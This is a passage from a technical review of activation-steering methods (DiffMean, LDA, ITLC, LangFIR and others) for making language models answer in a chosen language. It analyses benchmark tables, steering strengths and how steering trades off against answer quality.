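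English keeps fewer features than the other languages. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts, but the filter could also contribute. A feature counts as active in a sequence if any token activates it. Suppose 2% of the vocabulary activates a German feature and 20% activates an English one. In a sequence of 30 random tokens, the German feature is active with probability 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%, and the English one with probability 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%. With τ = 0.8, the filter keeps the German feature and discards the English one, although both are specific to their language.

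Wong and colleagues used the same kind of translation prompt as Zhong and colleagues, with twelve target languages and three datasets. Their combined score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by the BLEU score of those outputs.

| Model | Measure | DiffMean | LangFIR | Language named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Right language | 53.5% | 62.2% | 82.4% |
| | Combined score | 15.3 | 15.5 | 22.2 |
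| Gemma 3 4B | Right language | 85.3% | 72.2% | 94.0% |
| | Combined score | 23.9 | 26.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right language | 74.2% | 67.7% | 95.2% |
| | Combined score | 22.2 | 23.4 | 34.7 |

In the two larger models, LangFIR produces the right language less often than DiffMean but has a higher combined score because its BLEU is higher. Naming the language in the prompt works better than either method, but not when the model has to answer questions in another language about a long English passage. In that case the prompted model nearly always answers in English, and its average F1 is 10.8, against 18.9 for DiffMean and 19.4 for LangFIR.

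LangFIR fails completely in some languages, which its average scores don't show. On short sentences from the Tatoeba collection, steering made Llama 3.1 write Spanish 95% of the time but never Czech, Turkish, Chinese or Dutch. Wong and colleagues attribute the failures to the quality of the autoencoders and to tuning the settings on only four languages, though Chinese was one of the four. For this dataset they chose τ = 1, which discards any feature inactive in even one of the 100 sentences and so may have removed useful features.

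Wong and colleagues also tested overwriting, which achieved a combined score of only 6.6 in Llama 3.1 with text in one language, compared with 19.5 in Zhong and colleagues' test. The choice of languages cannot explain the whole gap, because Spanish, French, German and Chinese scored between 3.7 and 14.0. A more likely cause is that Wong and colleagues tried α = 0.2 and 0.6 but not 0.4, the value Zhong and colleagues used for this model.

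### A constant push at the last layer

LangFIR's features are strongest in late layers, but its best steering layers were mostly near or just past the middle. One reason may be that a fixed vector can do little when no layers follow it. Adding αv there raises a token's logit by α(e · v), apart from the final rescaling. A French word's logit then rises by the same amount whether or not the word fits the sentence, so the unsteered state must already favour the right French word over other French words.

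Late steering should therefore work better for correcting occasional slips than for switching languages entirely. Goncharov and colleagues test something closer to occasional slips, since the text they steer back to English began in English. The limit also applies less strictly to their method because they steer the second-to-last layer and their shift varies from token to token.

The same algebra changes the interpretation of another late-layer result. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) added three autoencoder features to the last layer of Gemma 3 12B just before it answered multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on a two-option test of cause and effect rose from 54.5% to 65.8% across nine languages. They conclude that strengthening a language's features helps the model work in that language.

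But the steering vector in that experiment is the same for every question in a language, so it shifts the balance between answers A and B by the same amount each time. The final rescaling cannot change which answer scores higher. The gain must therefore come from correcting a general preference for one letter, which is plausible because guessing would give 50%. Steering at layer 6 gave about the same gain on the validation questions, so the result is not evidence for steering at late layers.

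### What the methods need

Like ITLC, all three methods need access to the model's hidden states. Their other requirements differ.

| Method | Text used to find the direction or dimensions | Trained component |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 200 parallel sentences per language pair | None |
| Overwriting | 50 sentences, parallel or in one language | None |
| LangFIR | 100 sentences in one language | Sparse autoencoder for the model and layer |

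LangFIR works about as well with ten sentences, but training an autoencoder takes far more text. Wong and colleagues could use only models with published autoencoders for every layer, which limited them to three, all with under 10 billion parameters.

Text in one language is enough to find the features or dimensions, but Zhong et al. and Wong et al. chose the layer and strength by comparing BLEU scores, which require reference translations. Wong et al. used 20 translated examples in each of four languages and applied the resulting settings to the other eight. Someone steering towards a language without translations would also have to borrow settings from other languages.

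## Does discriminant analysis find the right direction?

Lopo and colleagues build ITLC's vector from directions that distinguish languages well, but later layers may not use those directions to choose the output language. In a benchmark published in January 2026, a steering vector from LDA performed far worse than plain DiffMean. ITLC adds a different vector, so this result is only partial evidence against it.

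### The ranking in CLaS-Bench

*CLaS-Bench* contains 70 open-ended questions, each in 32 languages, covering general knowledge, reasoning, opinions, and creative and professional writing. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the English originals. The benchmark pairs each target language with every question in every language, which gives 70 × 32 = 2,240 test cases per target. Qwen3-8B grades relevance and is told to ignore the answer's language, so a good answer in the wrong language still gets full marks for relevance.

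The table shows averages over the 32 languages for two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, which was built for multilingual use.

| Method | Llama, right language | Llama, relevance | Llama, steering score | Aya, steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 83.5% | 85.5% | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Language neurons | 80.2% | 80.0% | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Prompt, instruction in English | 54.8% | 88.5% | 67.7 | 90.2 |
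| Prompt, instruction in target language | 53.5% | 90.4% | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Linear probe | 34.0% | 85.2% | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| DiffMean on autoencoder features | 29.5% | 74.3% | 42.3 | – |
| LDA | 13.9% | 79.3% | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| PCA | 48.6% | 8.9% | 15.1 | 7.1 |

The neuron method comes from Tang and colleagues. The probe method trains a classifier to tell the target language from others and uses its weights as the steering vector. The PCA method adds the part of each state that lies along the target language's 20 main directions of variation.

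The two score columns use different averages. Llama's overall score combines the average language rate with the average relevance, while Aya's is the mean of the 32 language scores. If Llama's scores were calculated like Aya's, they would be about 82 for DiffMean and 21 for LDA, so the gap between the two methods remains.

In Llama, PCA switches the language fairly often but leaves hardly any usable answers, while LDA leaves most answers intact but rarely switches the language. A vector with no effect would score about 3% for the right language, because one question in 32 is already in the target language. LDA scores less than 6% for 15 languages, including Greek, Kazakh and Swahili at 3.2% each.

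LDA works for some target languages, reaching 94.4% for Chinese, 48.3% for English and 46.1% for Swedish. For German, Hindi and Indonesian, the detailed results contain no language rate, and the main table lists a steering score of zero. The zeros may be missing measurements, since even a useless vector should score about 3%.

DiffMean beats both prompts in 26 of the 32 languages in Llama. Prompting does better in the other six:

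| Target language | Better of the two prompts | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 38.2 | 8.5 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 |
| Kazakh | 63.7 | 42.1 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 |
| Slovak | 83.5 | 77.7 |

Llama can write in most of these languages. When told in English to answer in Maltese, it does so 94.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% under DiffMean. The steered answers stay mostly relevant, which suggests that the vector for Maltese is too weak or points the wrong way. Prompting fails most clearly when the target is English. Llama then tends to answer in the language of the question, and the score is only 7.1.

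In Aya, both prompts beat DiffMean on average, so whether steering beats prompting depends on the model. LDA performs poorly regardless of the model.

### A different vector and less data

The LDA vector in *CLaS-Bench* is a single direction that separates the target language from a balanced mixture of all the others:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ(target) − μ(others))

The method scales w to length 1 and multiplies it by α. ITLC instead projects the difference between two class means onto 100 LDA directions. The two methods steer in the same direction when LDA separates only two languages, but with 204 languages the projection can keep much more of the plain difference in means.

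In the benchmark, DiffMean also has an advantage unrelated to covariance, because its vector subtracts the source language's mean. The LDA vector is the same for every source language, so it does not specifically remove Russian from a Russian question. The benchmark does not include a version of DiffMean that contrasts the target with all other languages, so its results do not separate the effect of subtracting the source mean from the effect of Σ⁻¹.

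*CLaS-Bench* also uses less data for LDA than for DiffMean, 100,000 tokens per language instead of 10 million, and acknowledges that this may affect the comparison. A larger sample would have been feasible, because the computation needed for a covariance matrix grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, and the size of the matrix depends on the number of dimensions. The paper gives this computation as the reason for the smaller sample, but incorrectly describes it as growing with the square of the sample size.

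A mean over 100,000 tokens is fairly precise, but the covariance matrix Σ is harder to estimate because Llama's hidden states have 4,096 entries, which gives Σ about 8.4 million distinct values. Even if the tokens were independent and the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would range from about 0.64 to 1.45. Inverting the estimated Σ then gives too much weight to directions whose variance is underestimated.

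That error is moderate, but it should be larger on real data. Neighbouring tokens are correlated, so 100,000 of them contain less information than 100,000 independent ones. The true variances also differ greatly between directions, and the inversion magnifies errors most where the variance is smallest. The probe, trained on 100,000 samples per class, steered Llama better than LDA did with a similar contrast between the target and other languages. Training a probe does not require inverting a covariance matrix, so a shortage of data may have hurt LDA more.

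### How a good separator can steer badly

Even with unlimited data, LDA can choose a direction that has little effect on the output. In the earlier two-language example, the means differed by (2, 1) and the variances were 4 and 1. Suppose the hidden state has a third entry, in which the means differ by only 0.1 but states of the same language hardly vary.

| Entry | Gap between languages | Variance within a language | Gap² / variance | LDA weight (gap / variance) |
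|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000 |

The third entry is by far the most useful for telling the languages apart, because its gap is ten standard deviations wide, compared with one for each of the others. LDA therefore points almost entirely along that entry, and the cosine between the LDA direction and the difference in means is only 0.05.

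With both vectors scaled to length 5, steering changes the state as follows:

- DiffMean adds (4.47, 2.23, 0.22).
- LDA adds roughly (0.0025, 0.005, 5).

LDA moves the third entry by fifty times the gap between the languages and leaves the other two almost unchanged. If the first two entries determine the output language in later layers, the model keeps writing in the source language. Its answers may also stay coherent if those layers make little use of the third entry. This would match the high relevance and few language switches in the benchmark.

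Directions like the third entry do exist in real models. Holmström and colleagues found that some layers of Qwen3 encode language in directions with very little variance. Low variance alone does not prove that a direction is unused, because later layers may multiply it by large weights. *CLaS-Bench* offers a different explanation, that methods trained on language labels may overfit to features of their training text. An overfitted direction should separate languages poorly in new text, whereas an unused one should separate them well and still fail to steer. The benchmark does not test the two explanations against each other.

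Its other measurements do show that the layers best for recognising languages can differ from the layers best for steering. In Llama, LDA separates the languages best in late layers, but steering with LDA worked best at layer 16 of 32.

This problem affects ITLC less because its pseudo-inverse removes as much of the extra weight as the LDA space allows. If the example had four languages whose means did not lie in one plane, ITLC's vector would be (2, 1, 0.1), the same as DiffMean's.

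Dropping directions brings the risk back. In the example, keeping only the direction that separates the languages best could leave a vector close to (0, 0, 0.1). ITLC's high success rates show that the 100 directions it keeps are enough to switch languages in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but not that the other 103 are useless or that LDA gives better directions than a simpler method would have.

ITLC and *CLaS-Bench* also measure within-language scatter differently. *CLaS-Bench* fits LDA to the states of single tokens, which gives little weight to directions that vary a lot from one token to the next. Directions that affect word choice probably vary in this way. ITLC uses sentence averages, which smooth out much of that variation. This could make its directions more useful for steering, though nobody appears to have compared the two.

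### LangFIR's LDA baseline

*LangFIR* also compares LDA and DiffMean, this time using the same 100 sentence pairs per language for both. Both methods' vectors are scaled to the same length before a tuned strength is applied. The table gives a score combining language rate and BLEU for translation, and F1 for answers in another language to questions about an English passage.

| Model | Translation: none | Translation: LDA | Translation: DiffMean | Questions: none | Questions: LDA | Questions: DiffMean |
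|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.8 | 2.0 | 15.3 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 22.7 | 22.2 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 20.7 |

Averaged over the three models, LDA scores 13.3 for translation and DiffMean scores 20.5. Most of the gap comes from the two Gemma models. On Llama, LDA is slightly ahead overall and wins in nine of the twelve languages, including German (30.9 to 23.6) and Indonesian (19.5 to 15.6). It does much worse than DiffMean in Chinese (12.0 to 24.4), which was its best language in *CLaS-Bench*.

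LDA can therefore steer Llama well under some conditions, as in the translation task. The source text there is always English, so the prompt already makes output in another language more likely. In the question-answering task, the passage strongly favours English output, and LDA does no better than no steering. An LDA vector may be strong enough to determine the output language when the prompt leaves it open, but too weak to override the language of the prompt.

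Tuning limits what this comparison can show about the directions. For translation in Llama, Wong and colleagues used LDA at layer 12 or 15 with α = 2.5, and DiffMean at layer 18 or 21 with α = 10. Each method had the layer and strength that suited it on the validation data, but the two were never compared at the same layer and strength. In the Gemma models, most of the strengths they tried were ten times as large as the one before, so the search could easily have missed a method's best value.

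The small sample creates another uncertainty, because a hundred short sentences contain only a few thousand tokens, hardly enough to estimate a covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions. A common remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimated matrix towards one with equal variance in every direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, notes that LDA and DiffMean point the same way with such a matrix, so strong shrinkage would make LDA more like DiffMean. If Wong and colleagues used it, part of the agreement in Llama would come from shrinkage. But the large gap on the question-answering task suggests that the vectors or their settings still differed considerably.

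### Separation as a predictor of steering

How well two groups of hidden states separate can help predict whether steering will work, but the result depends on how researchers measure separation. The strongest evidence concerns the plain difference in means. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about persona, truthfulness and safety. They measured how much the logit gap between the two answers grew with steering strength, and compared this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

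SNR = |Δ|² / (total variance of group 1 + total variance of group 2)

The correlation between the ratio and steerability was 0.76 over all models and datasets, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation was 0.74 after allowing for differences between datasets or between layers. Measures based on the more complex geometry of the two groups predicted steerability less well.

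The signal-to-noise ratio sums the variance over all directions before dividing, whereas LDA compares the gap with the variance along each direction separately. In the example, adding the third entry raises LDA's measure of separation from 2 to 102 but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.5. A tiny, very consistent difference therefore barely affects the measure that predicts steering. The finding favours differences in means that are large compared with the overall spread, and it does not imply that steering along the LDA direction works better.

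Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial hidden states by combining a known direction with other features that acted as noise. The difference in means was generally closer to the true direction when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91). This suggests why the ratio might predict steering, but the results from real models are only correlations. None of the tests involved languages or freely written text.

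Braun's thesis compared separation along the LDA direction with separation along the line between the class means in Llama 2 7B. Separation along the line between the means predicted how well steering worked, but it had no significant correlation with separation along the LDA direction. For one hard-to-steer behaviour, the two groups were still completely separate along the LDA direction. Braun concludes that separation predicts reliable steering whichever projection is used to measure it, but the LDA results support this only weakly.

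The complete separation is also less impressive than it looks, because Braun fitted LDA to 1,000 states and measured the separation on the same states. With 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. LDA can therefore find a direction that fits the sample but has nothing to do with the behaviour.

A classifier's direction can be close to the difference in means (DiffMean). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared DiffMean with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the two groups overlapped more, it was 0.80. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be the better choice when groups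 are hard to separate.

The choice matters for languages in *CLaS-Bench*, although by that reasoning it hardly should. Its probes identify languages in Llama with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, yet the steering score is 48.6 for the probe and 84.5 for DiffMean. Part of the gap may arise because the probe contrasts the target language with all other languages instead of with the source language. Another possible reason is that many different directions can separate groups that lie far apart, so near-perfect accuracy doesn't show which direction steers best.

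*CLaS-Bench* takes DiffMean from 2023 work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who studied how models represent true and false statements rather than languages.

### The missing test of ITLC's vector

Comparing ITLC's shift vector δ with the plain difference in means Δ at the same layer would directly settle the question for this method. In their main experiments, Lopo and colleagues compare ITLC with prompts and worked examples but not with DiffMean. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no such comparison elsewhere.

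The first step would be to compare the lengths of δ and Δ, which requires no text generation. When the mask has no effect, δ is a projection of Δ, so the ratio of δ's length to Δ's equals the cosine between them. A ratio of 0.95 would mean that ITLC's vector is close to DiffMean, although the part it drops would still be 31% as long as Δ. A ratio of 0.4 would mean that LDA removes most of the difference in means.

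Steering with both vectors could then answer two separate questions:

- With the same α, any difference in the output comes from the part that ITLC drops.
- With the same length, δ moves the state further in LDA coordinates. This shows which direction achieves more for a change of a given size.

Another test could add only the part that LDA drops, Δ − δ. If this makes the model switch languages, LDA has discarded something useful. If it only makes the answers worse, dropping that part is an advantage.

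A further control would test whether LDA is needed or whether any sensible reduction to 100 dimensions would do. It would apply PCA to the 204 class means and project Δ onto the 100 directions along which the means vary most. Unlike LDA, this method does not correct for the variation within each language. If it steered as well as ITLC, that correction would be unnecessary.

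## How much strength can be added before meaning suffers?

Steering in a good direction can still fail if it is too weak or too strong. In ITLC, α = 1 moves the average source state onto the average target state in LDA coordinates. But α = 0.5 worked best for reducing language confusion, and α = 1 did much worse.

### ITLC's sweep over α

Lopo and colleagues tried ten steering strengths on the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table shows LCPR, the combined line-level and word-level score. In the first three score columns, the prompts are in English and name the target language. In the last column, the prompts are already in the target language, and steering covers both the prompt and the answer.

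| α | Prompt only | Generated only | Both | Both, prompt in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 65.3 |
| 0.1 | 34.0 | 35.1 | 39.5 | 64.2 |
| 0.2 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| 0.3 | 46.0 | 48.1 | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| 0.4 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 75.9 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 78.9 | 60.0 |
| 0.6 | 63.9 | 71.4 | 77.2 | 57.0 |
| 0.7 | 64.6 | 69.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.8 | 65.7 | 65.8 | 68.2 | 49.0 |
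| 0.9 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 61.0 | 40.4 |
| 1.0 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 36.6 |

Prompt-only steering peaks at α = 0.8 and loses less than three points by α = 1. Generated-only steering peaks at 0.6 and then loses 20 points. Steering both peaks highest, at 0.5, and then loses 26 points.

When steering is too strong, the model produces the target language less reliably. With both stretches steered, the line-level pass rate falls from 85.1% at α = 0.5 to 61.1% at α = 1. In the earlier test with plain English questions, steering both stretches at α = 1 put 99.9% of answers in the right language, but that test gave each short answer from the instruct model a single language label. In the sweep, answers could be about five times as long and every line had to pass, so a text that broke down halfway would fail.

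### Overshoot

An invented example shows how steering can go too far. Suppose a single axis separates English from French at the middle layer. English states average 0 and French states average 10, with a standard deviation of 2 in both languages. Moving from the English average to the French average then takes a shift of 10.

| Token | Before steering | After α = 0.5 | After α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
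| In an English question | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| In an English question that asks for French | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| French word the model has just written | 10 | 15 | 20 |

At α = 1, the shift moves the state for a plain English question exactly to the French mean. A request for French may already have moved the state part of the way, so the full shift would then overshoot the mean. This could explain why the best strength in the sweep is below 1.

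The last row probably matters most. Once the model starts writing French, its own French words become part of its input, and their states already resemble those of French text. Steering the generated tokens adds the full shift on top of this and moves their states five standard deviations beyond the French mean, where the later layers have had little training. Prompt-only steering doesn't shift these tokens, which is consistent with its much slower loss of meaning.

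A long steering vector also drowns out the rest of the state once the model normalises its length before the next block. If the added vector is r times as long as the state and at right angles to it, the original state's share of the normalised result is

1 / √(1 + r²)

If the steering vector is orthogonal to the hidden state and r times as long, normalization shrinks the original hidden state to 1/√(1 + r²) of its usual size. This is 89% for r = 0.5, 71% for r = 1 and 20% for r = 5. Differences between tokens shrink by the same factor, so when r is large, the next block receives nearly the same input whatever the sentence is about.

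Adding the word "voilà", with the vector (0, 2), to the vocabulary in the earlier "lake" and "lac" example shows the effect on word choice. "Voilà" is unrelated to lakes but more strongly French than "lac".

| α | Logit of "lake" | Logit of "lac" | Logit of "voilà" | Probability of "lac" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 50% |
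| 8 | −3 | 10 | 13 | 5% |

With moderate steering, the model selects the French word that fits the sentence, but with strong steering it selects the word most strongly associated with French regardless of the sentence, and would select it again for the next token.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens follow this rise and fall in their simplified model. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower steering strengths than tokens inside it. Only the tokens most strongly associated with the target keep rising, and they eventually take all the probability. The proof assumes that each concept has a separate set of tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but it is closer to true for languages with different scripts than for a trait such as joy.

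### When the prompt is already in the target language

When a Korean user wants a Korean answer, ITLC adds only the Korean vector, rather than the difference between two language vectors. The states are already Korean, so any movement takes them away from where they normally lie. Lopo and colleagues likewise conclude that the vector displaces the states instead of strengthening their language features.

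At a low strength of α = 0.3, the line-level pass rate rises from 81.6% to 88.2%, while the word-level rate falls from 65.2% to 60.9%. More answers stay in the right language on every line, but a larger share of those answers contain stray words from other languages. At α = 1, the line-level rate drops to 70.0% and the word-level rate to 51.3%.

The average also hides large differences between languages. At α = 0.5, the strength that works best for English prompts, LCPR changes as follows in the base model:

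| Language of prompt and answer | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.3 | 7.8 |
| French | 59.5 | 26.1 |
| Portuguese | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Chinese | 89.1 | 94.9 |
| Vietnamese | 38.0 | 60.9 |

In the instruct model, Russian drops from 87.5 to 48.6, and to 16.0 with prompt-only steering at α = 0.8. Someone using ITLC on mixed traffic would therefore do better to switch it off when the prompt is already in the right language, at least for languages the model handles well.

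### Answer quality at full strength

LCPR measures only whether answers are in the right language, so the sweep cannot show when they stop making sense. Lopo and colleagues tested answer quality separately, but only at α = 1 and on answers of at most 50 tokens. They did not report quality at α = 0.5.

They asked the instruct model questions in English, steered it to answer in nine other languages, and compared its answers with reference answers. Besides BLEU, they used BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts using another language model's vectors. The baseline is the same model answering questions asked in the target language. The table gives averages over the nine languages, calculated from the results in the paper's appendix.

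| Set-up | Right language | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the target language | – | 6.5 | 62.9 |
| ITLC, prompt only | 83.2% | 8.2 | 62.8 |
| ITLC, generated only | 90.1% | 6.4 | 61.4 |
| ITLC, both | 99.9% | 3.1 | 60.0 |

The timing that controls the language best therefore has the lowest quality scores. The main text reports better average scores for ITLC, with a BLEU of 10.7 and a BERTScore of 63.0, but its figures do not agree with the appendix. They fully match the prompt-only results for Indonesian, Thai, French and Spanish. For Turkish, BLEU is 15.97 in the main text and 1.43 in the appendix. The Arabic scores in the main text, 11.88 and 65.5, appear in the appendix only for Spanish, under two different timings. In the same comparison for the base model, none of the nine languages match.

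If the appendix is right, prompt-only steering leaves BERTScore almost unchanged, but the improvement in BLEU is doubtful. It comes from Thai and Japanese, whose scores both rise from 0 to exactly 15.97. This looks like an artefact, perhaps because the software treated text without spaces as one long word. Over the other seven languages, BLEU falls from 8.4 to 6.0, and only French improves.

Lopo and colleagues also asked native speakers to rate 30 answers per set-up from 1 to 5:

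| Question → answer | Steered | Naturalness | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | No | 3.93 | 3.47 | 2.07 |
| Indonesian → Indonesian | No | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Thai → Thai | No | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| English → Indonesian | Yes | 2.77 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| English → Thai | Yes | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Indonesian → English | Yes | 3.40 | 2.33 | 2.03 |
| Thai → English | Yes | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

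Steering the model to answer an English question in Indonesian gives more relevant answers than asking the question in Indonesian, presumably because the model processes English questions better and steering preserves enough of that advantage. Relevance is still about a point lower than for English answers to English questions, though part of that gap may be due to the model's weak Indonesian.

The Thai results show that an answer can be labelled as the right language and still have little relevance. At α = 1, fastText classified at least 99% of the steered answers as Thai under every timing, but their average relevance was 1.07, so nearly all rated answers got the lowest mark. The model also writes poor Thai without steering, so steering is responsible for only part of this. The problem did not show up in BERTScore, where prompt-only steering into Thai scored slightly above the Thai baseline.

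Steering for other properties can also raise the target score while making the text worse. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the strength of a DiffMean vector from 0.2 to 0.4 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model raised the score for the wanted concept from 0.50 to 0.82, but lowered the combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times that strength, the combined score was 0.04, while the concept score was still rising because the grader recognised the concept in incoherent text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found the best balance at moderate strengths in Qwen2.5-7B.

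### Strength and depth

*CLaS-Bench* compares steering at different layers and strengths α, where α is the length of the added vector. With DiffMean vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, α = 1 was enough for a steering score above 80 at early layers. Later layers needed a larger α, and α = 5 worked best around layer 20 of 32. Strong steering severely damaged coherence at early layers, while relevance stayed stable at late layers even at high strengths.

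The benchmark paper suggests that late layers store language in a more modular way, so changing it there disturbs less. A simpler explanation is that hidden states grow longer with depth. Suppose a state has length 2 at an early layer and 20 at a late one, and a vector of length 5 is added at right angles to it. The component along the original state is then 37% of the result's length at the early layer and 97% at the late one. An early change also passes through more layers, which can amplify it. Setting the steering strength α as a fraction of the typical state length at each layer would show whether late layers are still more tolerant.

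PCA's very low relevance in Llama fits this pattern, since its chosen setting was α = 5 at layer 4. Aya Expanse doesn't fit, because DiffMean worked best at layer 4 with α = 10 and relevance still averaged 92.1%. Aya's hidden states may have larger norms at that layer, but the benchmark does not report them. A strength that is safe in one model may therefore be unsafe at the same depth in another.

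The benchmark also uses one strength for all 32 languages, and the cost in relevance varies. Prompting offers a fair comparison only where the model mostly obeys the prompt, since answers in the wrong language may be easier to write. An instruction in the target language worked more than 80% of the time for three languages in Llama:

| Target | Prompt: right language | Prompt: relevance | DiffMean: right language | DiffMean: relevance |
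|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 82.7% | 94.9% | 99.3% | 94.6% |
| Thai | 80.6% | 92.3% | 99.1% | 84.5% |
| Swahili | 83.3% | 76.3% | 51.7% | 48.0% |

Steering into Vietnamese barely reduces relevance, while steering into Thai lowers it by about eight points. Steering into Swahili ruins many answers and still doesn't switch the language reliably. More strength would probably make the answers worse, so the problem is more likely the direction or the layer than the strength.

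Srivastav also found settings in newer models that switch the language and preserve meaning. The tests were a blinded comparison of meaning, BERTScore and ARC-Easy (a set of school science questions). Stronger or badly placed steering changed the meaning, broke the formatting or produced nonsense.

### Effects on translation and question answering

ReCoVeR's loss of correct answers in Swahili suggested that steering can hurt task performance even when the output is in the right language. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem directly in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*. They added the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature to the residual stream. They set the strength to the difference between the feature's activity in the target language and its average activity in five others.

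In translation from English into German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, steering was nearly as good as prompting at producing the right language, but its BLEU scores were much lower. These results are averages across the five languages.

| Model | Prompt: right language | Prompt: BLEU | Steering: right language | Steering: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.4% | 30.9 | 95.8% | 9.1 |
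| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 34.8 | 91.4% | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 30.7 | 90.6% | 14.8 |

Zwirner and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to text that the steered models added after a correct translation. One French translation, for example, ends in a long run of "2.2.2.2". Cutting the output after the translation would show how much the steering itself lowers translation quality. Some translations also contain errors. A German one begins "Auf Montag" instead of "Am Montag", and the Chinese translation of a sentence about a plane crash leaves out the crash.

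Halving the default strength sharply reduced both language accuracy and BLEU. Raising it by half increased language accuracy substantially and BLEU slightly, so the default was still below the point of visible damage. But the BLEU average includes outputs in the wrong language, and switching those to the right language raises the average. That increase could have hidden a drop in the quality of answers that were already in the right language.

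The second task avoids this problem by also giving a separate score for just the answers in the right language. Llama read an English passage and question and had to answer in another language. There were 100 questions per language, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct.

| Language | Method | Right language | Correct, all answers | Correct, right-language answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
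| German | Prompt | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Steered answers score four to seven points lower on correctness than prompted ones, but the prompted figure for Chinese is based on only 20 answers, so chance could explain differences of this size. The benefit of combining the methods is much clearer, since an instruction plus a steering vector produces the right language far more often than the instruction alone. Combining them may therefore allow weaker, safer steering.

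In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, steering improved accuracy over giving the model worked examples in English. The average gains were 4.9 points on MGSM and 2.8 on MSVAMP, both sets of maths problems, and 2.9 on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The best strength for every XNLI language was 3, the highest tried. XNLI only requires the model to choose one of three labels, so it may tolerate steering that would spoil a paragraph of generated text.

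### Adapting the strength to each token

A fixed α gives a token that is already French the same push as one that is still English. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, instead calculate a separate strength for every token and layer:

- They collect hidden states from prompts where the model shows the wanted behaviour and use PCA to keep the directions that hold 40% of the variance.
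- They measure a state's distance from the centre of this group in units of the group's spread in each direction, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance.
- They set a limit ε that 95% of the group's own states meet.
- They add the largest multiple of the steering vector that keeps the state within the limit.

Let x be the state's offset from the centre and u the steering vector, both in these units of spread. The edge of the allowed region is where |x + αu|² = ε². This is a quadratic equation in α, and its larger solution is

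α = [−x·u + √((x·u)² − |u|²(|x|² − ε²))] / |u|²

If the equation has no solution, the steered state cannot reach the region. The method then uses α = −x·u / |u|², which brings the state as close to the region as possible.

In the one-axis example, with ε = 2, the three tokens at 0, 3 and 10 get strengths of 1.4, 1.1 and 0.4, which move them all to 14, the far edge of the French region. The French token, which started at 10, no longer ends up at 20, but it still moves away from the French mean. A rule that aimed for the mean would use strengths of 1, 0.7 and 0.

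Vogels and colleagues compared their method with DiffMean at fixed strengths and with MERA, an earlier adaptive method that steers only until a state reaches a set position along the vector. The table shows averages across six models and three open-ended tests, which cover hallucination, short-sighted choices and refusal. The first score is the net share of unwanted answers that steering corrected.

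| Method | Net share corrected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.54 | 4.7 |

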